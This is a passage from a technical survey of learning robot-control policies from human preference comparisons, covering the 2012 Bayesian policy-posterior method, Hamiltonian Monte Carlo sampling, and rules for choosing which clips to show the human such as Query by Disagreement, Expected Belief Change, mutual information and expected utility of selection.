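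Their results with human answers are also nearly the same. Both groups used human comparisons that an earlier team collected for Preference Transformer, a method that fits a reward and then runs reinforcement learning. The tasks involve simulated walking and hopping robots. The "expert" data include runs by a skilled policy, and the "replay" data come from a policy still in training. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches expert behaviour.

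| Task and data | DPPO | Contrastive Preference Learning | Preference Transformer, An and colleagues' figures | Preference Transformer, Hejna and colleagues' figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 108.6 | 109.2 | 109.8 | 110.2 |
| Walker, replay | 50.9 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 107.2 | 109.1 | 67.8 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, replay | 73.2 | 72.4 | 59.7 | 78.9 |

The similarity may come partly from Hejna and colleagues copying DPPO's approach of training a separate predictor to label more pairs. The two sets of figures for Preference Transformer are much further apart. DPPO matches or beats Preference Transformer's scores from An and colleagues' own runs on all four datasets. Compared with the higher figures, DPPO is clearly better only on the hopper's expert data and much worse on the walker's replay data. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the replay answers for the walker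 do not follow regret, because one person gave them all using rules planned in advance.

DPPO's largest advantage came on a task where a robot hand with 24 joints manipulates a pen. It averaged 75.7, against 48.0 for Preference Transformer and 52.6 for the better of two methods that had access to the true reward. When An and colleagues added their predictor's smoothing technique to Preference Transformer, its score on the pen task rose only to 51.8, so most of DPPO's gain on that task seems to come from scoring the policy directly. On a kitchen task, the same change raised Preference Transformer from 44.1 to 49.4, close to DPPO's 51.0. An and colleagues supplied the human answers for the kitchen task themselves.

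They also repeated some experiments with a program that always chose the clip with more reward. One of the methods they compared did much worse with the program's answers than with people's. They conclude that the two kinds of answer are not interchangeable, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use only a synthetic expert.

### What the learner can reuse

A posterior over policies depends on the environment in which the learner collected the answers. If the car gets a stronger engine, the best policy may be to drive straight up the hill, but the policies with high posterior probability may still back up the opposite slope first. A reward for reaching the flag would still be valid, and the learner could use it to train a new policy without asking more questions.

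This advantage depends on having learned the right reward, which preferences do not guarantee. Knox and colleagues show that under the summed-reward model, adding a constant to every step's reward changes no preference between clips of equal length. The answers are therefore the same whether each step carries a penalty of 1 or a bonus of 1. With the bonus, the best policy is to avoid the flag for ever. They prove that unlimited answers based on regret identify a reward with the right optimal policies, but this guarantee does not extend to new environments.

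If people answer by regret but the learner assumes they compare summed reward, the learner may also mistake the optimal advantage for the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. The optimal advantage works as a reward in the original environment because it leads to the same best policy. But it depends on how much worse each action is than the best one under that environment's dynamics, so it loses much of a reward's reusability when the dynamics change.

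Learning a policy directly avoids both fitting a reward and running reinforcement learning, which can make training faster and the model smaller. When learning from images, Hejna and colleagues trained their method in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, while a method that also learned a reward and value functions took 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters. A standard reinforcement-learning method needed 3.84 million extra steps in the environment and still did not consistently do better than their method. The 2012 method avoids the same work but adds some back by simulating each candidate policy.

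### Which model fits human answers

The most direct evidence favours regret over summed reward. Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, then asked them to compare short paths. They kept 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average prediction error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to each answer, where lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability given to the actual answer was about 57, 54 and 50 percent, respectively. Even regret leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

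Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether training or the wording of the question changes how people judge. In a new game, people trained to judge by summed reward followed it less closely than untrained people followed regret, though each group had only ten people. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward.

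People may not know what optimal behaviour looks like, and newer models allow for this. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds the person's estimate of what will follow, correct or not, to a clip's reward. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) assume that the person estimates how well the policy shown would do if it continued. In their example, the agents in two clips have the same average distance from a goal, but one is approaching it and the other is moving away. Summed reward may not distinguish the clips, but their model favours the approaching agent.

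Neither human study tested distance to a target, and the participants had learned a reward rather than a way of behaving. Wilson and colleagues instead ask which clip is most similar to the target behaviour, and the effect of wording suggests that this question could produce different answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered asking "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" to elicit judgements based on regret, but chose another wording. Knox and colleagues have published their data, so one could calculate how well the 2012 distance predicts the same 1,812 answers, using the game's optimal policy as the target.

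## Computing the posterior over policies

Each answer adds one factor to the posterior. With the response model of Wilson and colleagues, in which the expert tends to pick the clip closer to the target's behaviour, the posterior is

P(θ | D) ∝ Π_m exp(−θ_m² / (2σ²)) × Π_q Φ(z_q)^(y_q) (1 − Φ(z_q))^(1 − y_q),

where z_q = (d(ξj, θ) − d(ξi, θ)) / σr.

The first product is the Gaussian prior, with one term for each weight θ_m. The second has one term for each query q, which is Φ(z_q) if the expert chose ξi (y_q = 1) and 1 − Φ(z_q) if the expert chose ξj (y_q = 0). Wilson and colleagues set σ² to 2 and σr to 1.

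The integral that normalizes the right-hand side has no simple formula. Even a Gaussian prior does not give a Gaussian posterior, because the logarithm of the likelihood is not quadratic in θ. Φ is an S-shaped curve, and the distances inside it are averages over simulated runs, which can rise and fall in complicated ways as θ changes. Tabulating the density is also impractical, since ten values for each of the car's 16 weights already make 10^16 candidates. But the learner can compare two candidates, because the unknown constant cancels when one density is divided by the other, and sampling methods need only this ratio.

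### Sampling with a rolling ball

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move through parameter space so that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest version proposes a small random step and accepts it if the posterior density is higher there. Otherwise, it accepts the step with a probability equal to the new density divided by the old one. With many parameters, most random steps lead to points with lower density, so the chain moves slowly.

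Wilson and colleagues use Hybrid Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the gradient of the posterior. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* (Mukherjee and Vats, 2026) explains the method with a ball in a frictionless bowl. The height of the bowl at θ is U(θ) = −log P(θ | D), so probable policies lie near the bottom. For each new sample, the learner gives the ball a random push p, lets it roll for a set time, and proposes the point it reaches. A ball that climbs far up the side slows down and rolls back. The method was called "hybrid" because it combined Monte Carlo sampling with a way of simulating moving molecules, a combination physicists introduced in 1987 for calculations about quarks.

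A computer approximates the rolling with *leapfrog* steps of size ε. In the form that *Incorporating the ChEES Criterion into Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025) gives, each step changes the push, then the position, then the push again:

p ← p + (ε/2) ∇log P(θ | D),

θ ← θ + ε p,

p ← p + (ε/2) ∇log P(θ | D).

After a fixed number of steps, the learner compares the total energy H = U(θ) + ‖p‖²/2 at the start and the end, and accepts the proposal with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). Exact simulation of the motion would conserve H, so the learner would accept every proposal. Rejections correct for the errors introduced by taking finite steps.

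Mukherjee and Vats give a one-parameter example whose target is a standard normal distribution, so that U = θ²/2. The ball starts at θ = 2 with a push of −2, and exact motion would take it to −2.65 after two units of time. Four leapfrog steps of size 0.5 take it to −2.73, so a single proposal crosses almost the whole distribution. H rises from 4 to 4.11, so the learner accepts the proposal with probability 0.90.

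### The gradient, and a minus sign that doesn't belong

The gradient has a part from the prior and a part from each answer. For one weight θ_m, the prior contributes −θ_m/σ², which pulls the weight towards zero. If the expert chose ξi, the answer contributes

[N(z) / Φ(z)] × (1/σr) × [∂d(ξj, θ)/∂θ_m − ∂d(ξi, θ)/∂θ_m],

where N(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. If the expert chose ξj, −N(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) replaces the first factor. That factor measures how badly the candidate explains the answer. It is 2.37 at z = −2, where the candidate gave the expert's choice a probability of only 2 percent, and 0.06 at z = 2. Answers that a candidate already explains hardly move it.

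The derivative of d takes more work. The expected dissimilarity is a sum, over every run ξ* that the policy might produce, of f(ξ, ξ*) P(ξ* | θ), and only the probability depends on θ. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The logarithm of a run's probability is a sum over its steps, and the environment's transitions drop out because they don't depend on θ. This leaves

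∂d(ξ, θ)/∂θ_m = E[f(ξ, ξ*) × Σ_t ∂log π(a_t | s_t, θ)/∂θ_m].

The learner estimates this by simulating N runs of the candidate policy, multiplying each run's dissimilarity by its sum of log-probability gradients, and averaging the products. For a softmax policy, the gradient of log π(a | s, θ) with respect to action b's weights is φ(s) × (1 − π(b | s)) if b is the action taken, and −φ(s) × π(b | s) otherwise.

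Wilson and colleagues mistakenly put a minus sign in front of this expectation, as a one-step example shows. Suppose a policy pushes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the clip shows a push to the right, and the two actions are 2 apart. Then d = 2(1 − p), and its derivative is −2p(1 − p), which is negative because raising θ brings the policy closer to the clip. In the expectation, a push to the right contributes nothing because its dissimilarity is zero. A push to the left has probability 1 − p, dissimilarity 2 and log-probability gradient −p, so it contributes −2p(1 − p), which matches the derivative without an extra minus sign.

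With the printed sign, the query answers would move the sampler away from policies that fit them, while the prior would still move it in the right direction. The error may come from the usual HMC convention, in which the energy is minus the log density. Wilson and colleagues call the log density itself the energy and pick the sample that maximizes it. A program with the wrong sign could still draw from the right distribution, because the accept step compares densities, not gradients. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* reviews a variant that relies on this to compute the simulated path with fast approximations. But with the wrong sign most proposals would be poor, so the successful experiments suggest a misprint.

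The gradient estimate is also very noisy for long clips. Suppose the policy in the example pushes left or right with equal probability at each of K steps, and the clip always pushes right. For a standard error of half the true value, the learner needs about 47 runs when K is 10 and about 1,200 when K is 300. A standard remedy is to subtract the average dissimilarity from each run's dissimilarity before multiplying. This leaves the expected value unchanged because the log-probability gradients average to zero, and in this example it reduces the number of runs needed to about eight for either length. The formula in the 2012 paper omits this correction, and Wilson and colleagues do not report N.

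### Returning one policy

The learner returns the best of its samples as the MAP policy, which may be far from the true peak when there are many weights. If the posterior over the bicycle's 100 weights were Gaussian, the best of 1,000 independent samples would typically have a log density about 31 below the peak. With the acrobot's 12 weights, the gap would be about 1. A few steps of gradient ascent from the best sample would narrow the gap. The learner also estimates each density from simulated runs, so picking the highest estimate favours samples whose estimates are too high by chance.

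Wilson and colleagues mention that the learner could average over the posterior instead, but don't test this. Averaging can fail when the posterior has more than one peak. Suppose half of the samples steer a bicycle to the left of a tree with probability 0.95 at each step, and the other half steer to the right with the same probability. Averaging either their weights or their action probabilities gives a policy that steers left half of the time, so the rider wobbles towards the tree. If the learner instead draws one sample at the start of each ride and keeps to it, the rider usually gets past the tree.

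*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) defines a policy by averaging over a posterior on deterministic policies. The posterior density depends on expected return, so the reward has to be known. The averaged policy acts at random in states where the posterior gives weight to policies that choose different actions.

### New simulated runs for old queries

Researchers disagree about what sampling from the posterior requires. Wirth and colleagues write that it takes a lot of computation but no new trajectory samples. Akrour and colleagues had written in 2013 that updating the posterior requires many runs to measure how similar a policy is to the stored clips.

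The algorithm confirms what Akrour and colleagues say. Because d(ξ, θ) is an average over the candidate's own runs, the sampler has to simulate N new runs for every stored query whenever it moves to a new θ. It uses the same N runs for both clips of a query, since the clips start in the same state. The statement by Wirth and colleagues is true only of runs on a real system or runs that the expert has to watch. Elsewhere in their survey, they list the method among those that must be able to simulate the system from arbitrary states.

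With 50 stored queries, 20 runs per query, ten leapfrog steps per proposal and clips of ten steps, each proposal takes about 100,000 simulator steps. With the bicycle's 300-step clips, each proposal takes about 3 million, so 1,000 proposals take about 3 billion. The learner has to update the posterior again after each new answer.

The learner could save some of this work by reusing old runs, weighting each by how much more probable its actions are under the new θ than under the old one. This works for small changes in θ and short clips, but a 5 percent difference in probability per step can compound to a factor of more than two million over 300 steps.

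Akrour and colleagues reduce computation in another way in their own system, which keeps a posterior over the weights of a utility function. They store a set of candidates and multiply each one's importance by the probability of the latest answer under that candidate. They draw a new set only when a few candidates carry most of the importance. A learner with stored policies could do the same, and between redraws it would need new runs only for the latest query.

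### Errors in the estimated posterior

The accept step also depends on simulated distances, so it doesn't fully correct the sampler's errors. An average over N runs is unbiased, but applying Φ to it introduces bias. If the estimate of z has a Gaussian error with standard deviation s, the expected value of the estimated likelihood is Φ(z/√(1 + s²)) instead of Φ(z). With z = 2 and s = 1, this is 0.92 instead of 0.98. The learner in effect treats the expert as noisier than the model assumes, by a factor of √(1 + s²), so its posterior tends to be too wide.

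Statisticians have studied samplers of this kind. *Pseudo-Marginal Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2016) shows how to sample from the exact posterior using an estimated likelihood, if the estimate is never negative and is correct on average. Wilson and colleagues' estimate is not correct on average. *Noisy Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for doubly-intractable distributions* (2017) is closer to their method because it uses Monte Carlo estimates in both the gradients and the accept step. *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2014) treats a noisy gradient as the true gradient plus Gaussian noise, and changes the equations of motion to make the sampler more robust to that noise.

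A posterior with several separate peaks causes a different problem. A chain moves from one peak to another only if its momentum happens to carry it through the region of low probability between them, so it can stay around one peak and miss the others. Wilson and colleagues observed that Query by Disagreement often paired policies from different peaks, so the posterior in their experiments had several, and their sampler found more than one. However, they report no check on whether it visited the peaks in the right proportions. The return of the MAP policy can't show this, because a sampler can find one good policy and still misrepresent the posterior uncertainty.

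### Directions that only the prior fixes

Adding the same vector c to every action's list of weights multiplies each exp(φ(s)·θ_a) by exp(φ(s)·c). This factor cancels in the softmax formula, so the policy doesn't change and no answer can provide information about c. As a result, 8 of the car's 16 dimensions have no effect on behaviour, nor do 4 of the acrobot's 12 or 20 of the bicycle's 100.

For the car, let θ_R and θ_L be the two lists of weights. The posterior splits into a part for their difference, θ_R − θ_L, and a part for their average. The answers depend only on the difference, so the average keeps its prior distribution. This doesn't harm the behaviour of any single sample, but it interferes with choosing the MAP policy. Variation in the average gives the log density a standard deviation of 2 across posterior samples, whereas an answer with probability 0.84 under one candidate and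 0.31 under another shifts their relative log density by only 1. A sample that explains the answers better can therefore have a lower posterior density than one that explains them worse, because the better sample has larger average weights.

To fix this, the learner could sample the car's eight differences directly, with a prior variance of 4, and have the same beliefs about behaviour. With more actions, it could subtract the average list from every action's list before comparing densities.

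The prior also matters in the directions that do affect behaviour. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) say in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that one advantage of priors is that they keep a few data points from pulling the learner far from the truth. How strongly this prior does so depends on the units of the features. The hand-set car policy described earlier, which pushes whichever way the car is moving, has a weight difference of 6 when velocity is rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The prior lowers its log density by 4.5 relative to all-zero weights. With velocity in Gymnasium's units, where the top speed is 0.07, the same policy needs a difference of about 86, and the penalty is about 918. Compared with a candidate that gives even odds on every answer, fifty answers could offset at most 35 of that penalty. Since the car learned from about 50 queries, Wilson and colleagues probably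 rescaled the velocity or used a simulator with other units.

### Approximate posteriors for large networks

The 2012 policies had at most 100 weights, but for neural networks, researchers have mostly given up exact sampling. The usual substitute is Christiano and colleagues' *ensemble*, several networks fitted to resampled data, which treats the learner as uncertain where the networks disagree. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, still call posterior inference over all of a network's parameters computationally prohibitive. They name ensembles and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of one network, as popular choices. Training several networks takes a lot of computation, and earlier studies found that dropout approximates the posterior poorly.

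*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* draws approximate posterior samples of the reward and the environment's dynamics by optimization. For each sample, the learner

1. keeps each comparison collected during learning with probability 0.75, and each one from an earlier dataset with probability 0.6;
2. shifts the centre of the prior by a random draw from the prior;
3. finds the parameters that best fit the altered problem, and treats them as one posterior sample.

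It does this twice per round, computes the best policy for each sample, and shows the rater one run of each policy. If there are no comparisons yet and the prior is centred on zero, the sampled reward weights are an exact draw from the prior. As comparisons accumulate, the samples become too similar. With many answers and a correct response model, their spread is the true posterior's spread multiplied by the ratio of the random multipliers' standard deviation to their mean. This ratio is 0.58 when answers are kept with probability 0.75, and 0.82 when they are kept with probability 0.6. A probability of 0.5 would give the right spread, but the published values performed best.

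Zhou and Biyik instead keep a Gaussian posterior over only a small number of directions in the space of a reward network's weights. A full Gaussian needs a covariance matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, which is 10,000 entries for the bicycle policy and 10^12 for a network with a million weights. Zhou and Biyik first train the network briefly and pick out the main directions in which its weights moved. An *extended Kalman filter*, which replaces the response curve with a straight line near the current estimate, then updates the Gaussian after each answer. The learner can draw any number of networks from the Gaussian without further training. On simulated control tasks, this method matched or beat four other approximate Bayesian methods in how much it learned per answer and how well its confidence matched its accuracy, and it ran much faster.

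The same filter could work on the 2012 policies without reducing the number of weights, since 100 is few enough. It would need simulated runs only for the latest query. But a Gaussian has a single peak, so the filter could not represent a rider who might want to pass the tree on either side.

The closest recent work that learns policies directly is *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026). It trains an ensemble of language models on preferences, without a separate reward model. The members share one large network, and each adds a small set of weights trained on its own part of the data. To generate text, the ensemble combines its members' predictions pessimistically at each token. The ensemble is meant to guard against overfitting, not to approximate a posterior. Because each member is trained on only its own part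 of the data, five members with equal parts would vary about √5 times as much as samples from a posterior based on all the data.

Bootstrapping could also produce an approximate posterior over large policies. The learner would reweight the answers at random, shift the prior, and train a policy with the likelihood from *Contrastive Preference Learning*, which needs no simulated runs. Each sample would require one full training run.

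## Rules for choosing the next comparison

After sampling from the posterior, the learner must choose its next query from infinitely many, most of which would provide very little information. Suppose one candidate policy for the car in the valley always pushes right, and another pushes whichever way the car is already moving. If a query starts with the car moving right, both policies push right and the clips look the same. If it starts with the car rolling left, the policies push in opposite directions for as long as the roll lasts, and ten steps are enough to tell them apart.

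Wilson and colleagues propose two rules for finding useful queries. Query by Disagreement (QBD) checks whether two policies from the posterior behave differently. Expected Belief Change (EBC) predicts how much the answer would change the posterior and takes about ten times as long.

### Query by Disagreement

QBD works as follows.

1. Draw a start state from the start-state distribution.
2. Draw two policies, θi and θj, from the posterior.
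3. Simulate several K-step runs of each policy from that state, and average the dissimilarity between the runs of one and the runs of the other. This estimates g = E[f(ξi, ξj)].
4. If g exceeds a threshold t, run each policy for K steps and show the expert the two runs.
5. Otherwise, return to step 1. After a set number of failures, use the start state and policies that gave the largest g.

The rule adapts *query by committee*, a method for training classifiers in which the learner draws two classifiers from its posterior and queries an example's label if their predictions differ.

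Wilson and colleagues choose t so that Φ(t/σr) = 0.95, which makes t about 1.645 when σr is 1. If the target would reproduce the first clip exactly, f* equals the dissimilarity between the two clips. When that dissimilarity is 1.645, the expert picks the first clip 95 percent of the time. No other target can make f* larger, so 95 percent is the highest this probability can be for clips whose dissimilarity just reaches t.

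This threshold may be too low to reject many pairs. If the designer codes the car's actions as +1 and −1, a single step with opposite actions adds 2 to the dissimilarity, which already exceeds t. The same t applies to the bicycle's 300-step clips, where an average difference of 0.0055 per step is enough to exceed it. In these units, QBD would accept most of the pairs it draws. Its advantage over the random baseline would then come mainly from drawing both policies from the posterior rather than the prior.

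QBD can also confuse randomness in a policy with uncertainty about the policy. Suppose the posterior has settled on a single policy, which pushes left or right with equal probability at every step. Any two draws are copies of the same policy, but their actions still differ on half of the steps on average. Over ten steps, the actions alone add 10 to g, about six times the threshold, so the learner keeps asking although it has nothing left to learn. With the same coding, two runs of any policy that picks its most likely action less than 96 percent of the time at each step differ by more than t on average.

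The learner could correct for this by also comparing each policy with itself. Let g_ij be the average dissimilarity between runs of θi and runs of θj, and let g_ii be the average between independent runs of θi. The corrected measure is

2g_ij − g_ii − g_jj.

It is zero for two copies of the same policy. Counting only the actions, it is 40 for one policy that always pushes right and another that always pushes left. The learner needs no extra simulation, because step 3 already produces several runs of each policy.

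In the response model, the average of f* over the clips that the two policies might produce is g_ij − g_ii if θi is the target and g_jj − g_ij if θj is the target. The corrected measure is the difference between these two values, so it shows how much the expert's predicted comparison depends on which policy is the target, while g shows only how different the clips look.

### Expected Belief Change

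For EBC, the learner first generates a set of candidate queries, drawing the start state and the two policies for each as in QBD. It then calculates how far each possible answer would move the posterior. Let y be 1 if the expert prefers ξi and 0 if the expert prefers ξj. The *variational distance* between the old and new posteriors is

V_y = ∫ |P(θ | D) − P(θ | D, y)| dθ.

The learner doesn't know the answer yet, so it weights the two distances by how probable it considers each answer:

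H = P(y = 1) V_1 + P(y = 0) V_0.

It asks the candidate query with the largest H.

This seems to require two new posteriors for every candidate, but the formula simplifies. Let p(θ) be the probability that the expert prefers ξi if θ is the target, and let p̄ be the average of p(θ) over the current posterior. By Bayes' rule, the answer y = 1 multiplies the density at θ by p(θ)/p̄. Therefore

V_1 = E|1 − p(θ)/p̄|, and p̄ V_1 = E|p̄ − p(θ)|.

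The other answer has probability 1 − p(θ) under θ and 1 − p̄ overall. The difference between these has the same size, so the second term of H equals the first, and

H = 2 E|p(θ) − p̄|.

H is thus twice the average distance between one policy's prediction and the average prediction. It is 0 if all policies make the same prediction, and reaches its maximum of 1 if policies with half of the posterior probability assign one answer probability 1 and the rest assign it probability 0.

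The formula Wilson and colleagues use can be simplified further. Its ratio of normalizing constants equals 1/p̄ for one answer and 1/(1 − p̄) for the other, and they already estimate these probabilities from posterior samples. They instead estimate the ratio with samples from the prior, to avoid sampling from a new posterior. These prior samples become less useful as answers accumulate. After 50 answers, a policy that gave each answer probability 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.005, while a policy that gave each answer even odds has a likelihood of about 10^−15, so the few prior samples that happen to fit well dominate the estimate.

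If there are only two policies and they are equally likely, H is the difference between their predictions. In the earlier example, the probability of the answer "ξi is better" was 0.841 under policy A and 0.309 under policy B, so H is 0.53. If the clips are so similar that the probabilities are 0.540 and 0.460, H falls to 0.08. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.977, H is only about 0.02, because both policies predict the same answer with near certainty.

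EBC avoids QBD's confusion in principle. If the posterior has settled on one policy, every sample gives the same prediction and H is zero, however randomly that policy acts. In practice, the learner has to estimate each p(θ) from simulated runs, and errors in these estimates can look like disagreement. For example, if the posterior has settled on the policy that pushes left or right with equal probability, a query comparing ten pushes to the right with ten to the left has a true H of zero. But if the learner simulates 20 fresh runs for every posterior sample and counts only the actions, the estimated H averages 0.61. The learner would then choose this worthless query over the useful one, which has an H of 0.53. Even with 1,000 runs per sample, the estimate averages 0.13. The learner can avoid the problem here by reusing the same random numbers for every sample, so that identical policies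 produce identical runs.

The extra simulation also explains why EBC is slower. To score 100 candidate queries with 100 posterior samples and 20 ten-step runs per sample, the learner needs 2 million simulator steps. With the same number of runs per sample, QBD needs 400 steps for each start state it tries. EBC could need far fewer steps if many candidates shared a start state, because the same runs would serve for all of them. Using one clip from each of the 100 samples, the learner could score all 4,950 pairs in 20,000 steps.

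### The same queries under other rules

Most later researchers have used other measures of a query's worth. The most common is *mutual information*, the amount by which the answer should reduce the entropy of the learner's beliefs about θ. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, made this easier to compute by measuring uncertainty about the answer instead of the parameters. For a two-way question,

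I = h(p̄) − E[h(p(θ))], where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The first term is large if the learner can't predict the answer, and the second is small if each policy on its own could predict it. As with the short formula for EBC, the learner needs only its current posterior samples to compute both terms.

Earlier work on experimental design had used this kind of measure, but Wilson and colleagues preferred the variational distance because it is symmetric and compares probabilities directly. Mutual information is now standard for learning rewards. Zhou and Biyik approximate the posterior over a neural network largely to compute mutual information, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses it to steer queries towards chosen features of the reward.

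*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced *volume removal* for comparing trajectories. The learner looks for the query whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the posterior before it is rescaled. For a query with two possible answers, the expected amount is 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the probability of one of the answers, averaged over the posterior.

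Christiano and colleagues use *ensemble variance*, where the learner picks the pairs of clips for which its networks' predictions of the answer vary most. By default, it has three networks and draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it shows.

The table shows all four measures for the three queries above and for a query with two identical clips. The two policies are equally likely and serve as the ensemble.

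| Probability of "ξi is better" under A and B | EBC | Mutual information (bits) | Volume removal | Ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.841 and 0.309 | 0.53 | 0.222 | 0.49 | 0.0708 |
| 0.540 and 0.460 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.0016 |
| 0.999 and 0.977 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 0.500 and 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical clips always get the highest possible volume removal score, so the rule can rank them above a useful query. In their example, a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the optimizer usually gets stuck at some other query before it reaches this maximum.

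Volume removal depends only on p̄, so it does not distinguish between policies that firmly disagree and policies that all give both answers equal probability. Either case can produce a p̄ of one half. Houlsby and colleagues make the same objection to an older rule, which picks the query with the least predictable answer and so can lead a learner to ask repeatedly where the answers are noisiest.

EBC and mutual information rank the second and third queries differently. The expected answer to the third query would change very little, but the unexpected answer would raise the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.96. Mutual information gives more weight to this rare but large change, so its ranking depends on the response model being right about very unlikely answers. If one answer in ten were random, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the mutual information would be only 0.001 bits for the third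 query and 0.004 bits for the second.

For two equally likely policies, ensemble variance ranks queries the same way as EBC, since it equals H²/4. With more policies the rankings can differ. For example, with ten equally likely policies, there might be one query where nine policies give each answer a probability of 0.5 and the tenth gives one answer a probability of 1. On a second query, five policies might give the first answer a probability of 0.4 and the other five give it 0.6. EBC is slightly higher for the second query (0.20 against 0.18), but variance is higher for the first (0.0225 against 0.0100), and so is mutual information (0.093 bits against 0.029). EBC counts many small disagreements as much as one large one, which may be a disadvantage when the learner is trying to rule policies out.

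Ensemble variance also depends on the form of the networks' predictions. If each network only picks a clip, the first two queries in the table have the same variance, because A and B pick different clips in both. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and found that it worsened performance on some tasks. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises a similar doubt about active selection for language models, whose outputs may already provide a rich pool of comparisons.

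### Knowledge that makes no difference

A query can be highly informative about θ without helping the learner behave better. Suppose four policies, A, B, C and D, are equally likely. A and B ride a bicycle the same way on a normal ride, and C and D share a different way. Within each pair, the policies differ only in how they react to a tilt that never occurs on a normal ride.

The learner can ask about that extreme tilt, which separates A and C from B and D with answer probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, or about normal riding, which separates A and B from C and D with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The EBC score is 0.90 for the first question and 0.80 for the second. Mutual information is also higher for the first, at 0.71 bits compared with 0.53. But the learner gets no information about how to ride normally from the first answer.

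*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes this criticism of mutual information in general. It points out that uncertainty about parameters can differ from uncertainty about the predictions that matter, and that a learner can't target uncertainty about those predictions without considering which inputs it will face. The 2012 method partly addresses this through the start-state distribution, since a designer can prevent the first question by leaving out the extreme tilt. That only works if the designer knows in advance which states are irrelevant.

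Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, build what matters into the rule itself. The designer supplies a measure of how well two reward functions agree. The learner then picks the query after which two random draws from the posterior should agree most. Adapted to policies, with S(θ, θ′) as the measure of agreement, the score is

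Σ_y E[P(y | θ) P(y | θ′) S(θ, θ′)] / E[P(y | θ)],

where θ and θ′ are independent draws from the current posterior. In the bicycle example, let S be 0 if two policies ride normally in the same way and −1 otherwise. The question about the extreme tilt scores −0.50, the same as asking nothing. The question about normal riding scores −0.18, so the learner asks that one.

Ellis and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot arm that had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient. They used a program to answer queries about one model of arm, then evaluated the learned reward on another. All three versions of their rule beat mutual information on all three measures of agreement. For a policy learner, a natural choice of S would be the negative of the dissimilarity between the policies' runs from the states where real episodes begin.

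A rule by Wilde and colleagues resembles QBD. It selects two probable reward functions, each of which gives the other's best trajectory a low reward. To score a pair, it adds up the advantage each function gives its own best trajectory over the other's, then multiplies the total by the two posterior probabilities. The corrected version of QBD adds up the same kind of advantage but measures closeness to a target instead of reward. QBD draws its two policies at random, whereas Wilde and colleagues search for the best pair, which requires finding an optimal trajectory for every reward function they consider.

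### Asking in order to choose well

A learner could also judge a question by its *expected value of information*, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the learner's final choice. In the bicycle example, suppose riding the way the expert wants is worth 1 and riding the other way is worth 0. Without asking, the learner can expect 0.5. Asking about normal riding raises this to 0.9, while asking about the extreme tilt leaves it at 0.5.

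Calculating the value of information directly is slow, because the learner has to find the best choice after every possible answer to every possible question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut while studying systems that recommend products. They score a set of options by its *expected utility of selection* (EUS), the expected utility of whichever option the user picks. For two options and a user who makes no mistakes,

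EUS(x₁, x₂) = E[max(u(x₁), u(x₂))],

where the expectation is over the system's beliefs about the user's utility function u. They prove that the set with the highest EUS is also a query with the highest value of information. A system that shows people the options they are most likely to want is therefore also asking the best next question.

*Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) describes a fast way to search for such a set. The method starts with any two options and works out which option the system would recommend if the user picked the first, and which if the user picked the second. It replaces the original pair with these two and repeats until the pair stops changing. The method may settle on a pair that is not the best, but with 506 products it took 0.05 seconds, while exact calculation of the value of information took two weeks.

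Akrour and colleagues brought EUS to reinforcement learning in *APRIL*. They say that their aim is a competent policy and that an accurate model of the expert's preferences is only a means to it. Their expert compares each new run with the best run so far, so the learner looks for a policy whose run x gives a high E[max(w·u_x, w·u_best)], where u_x and u_best are the feature vectors of the two runs and w is the unknown weight vector.

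Suppose the best run so far has utility 5 under every plausible w. Run X has utility 6 under every w. Run Z has utility 6 under half of them and −10 under the other half. X has an EUS of 6 and Z has 5.5, so the learner shows X, even though the answer would reveal nothing about w. Maximising mutual information would select Z instead. A run with utility 9 under half of the weights and 1 under the other half would have an EUS of 7 and be chosen over both, so the rule does encourage exploration when it could lead to higher utility.

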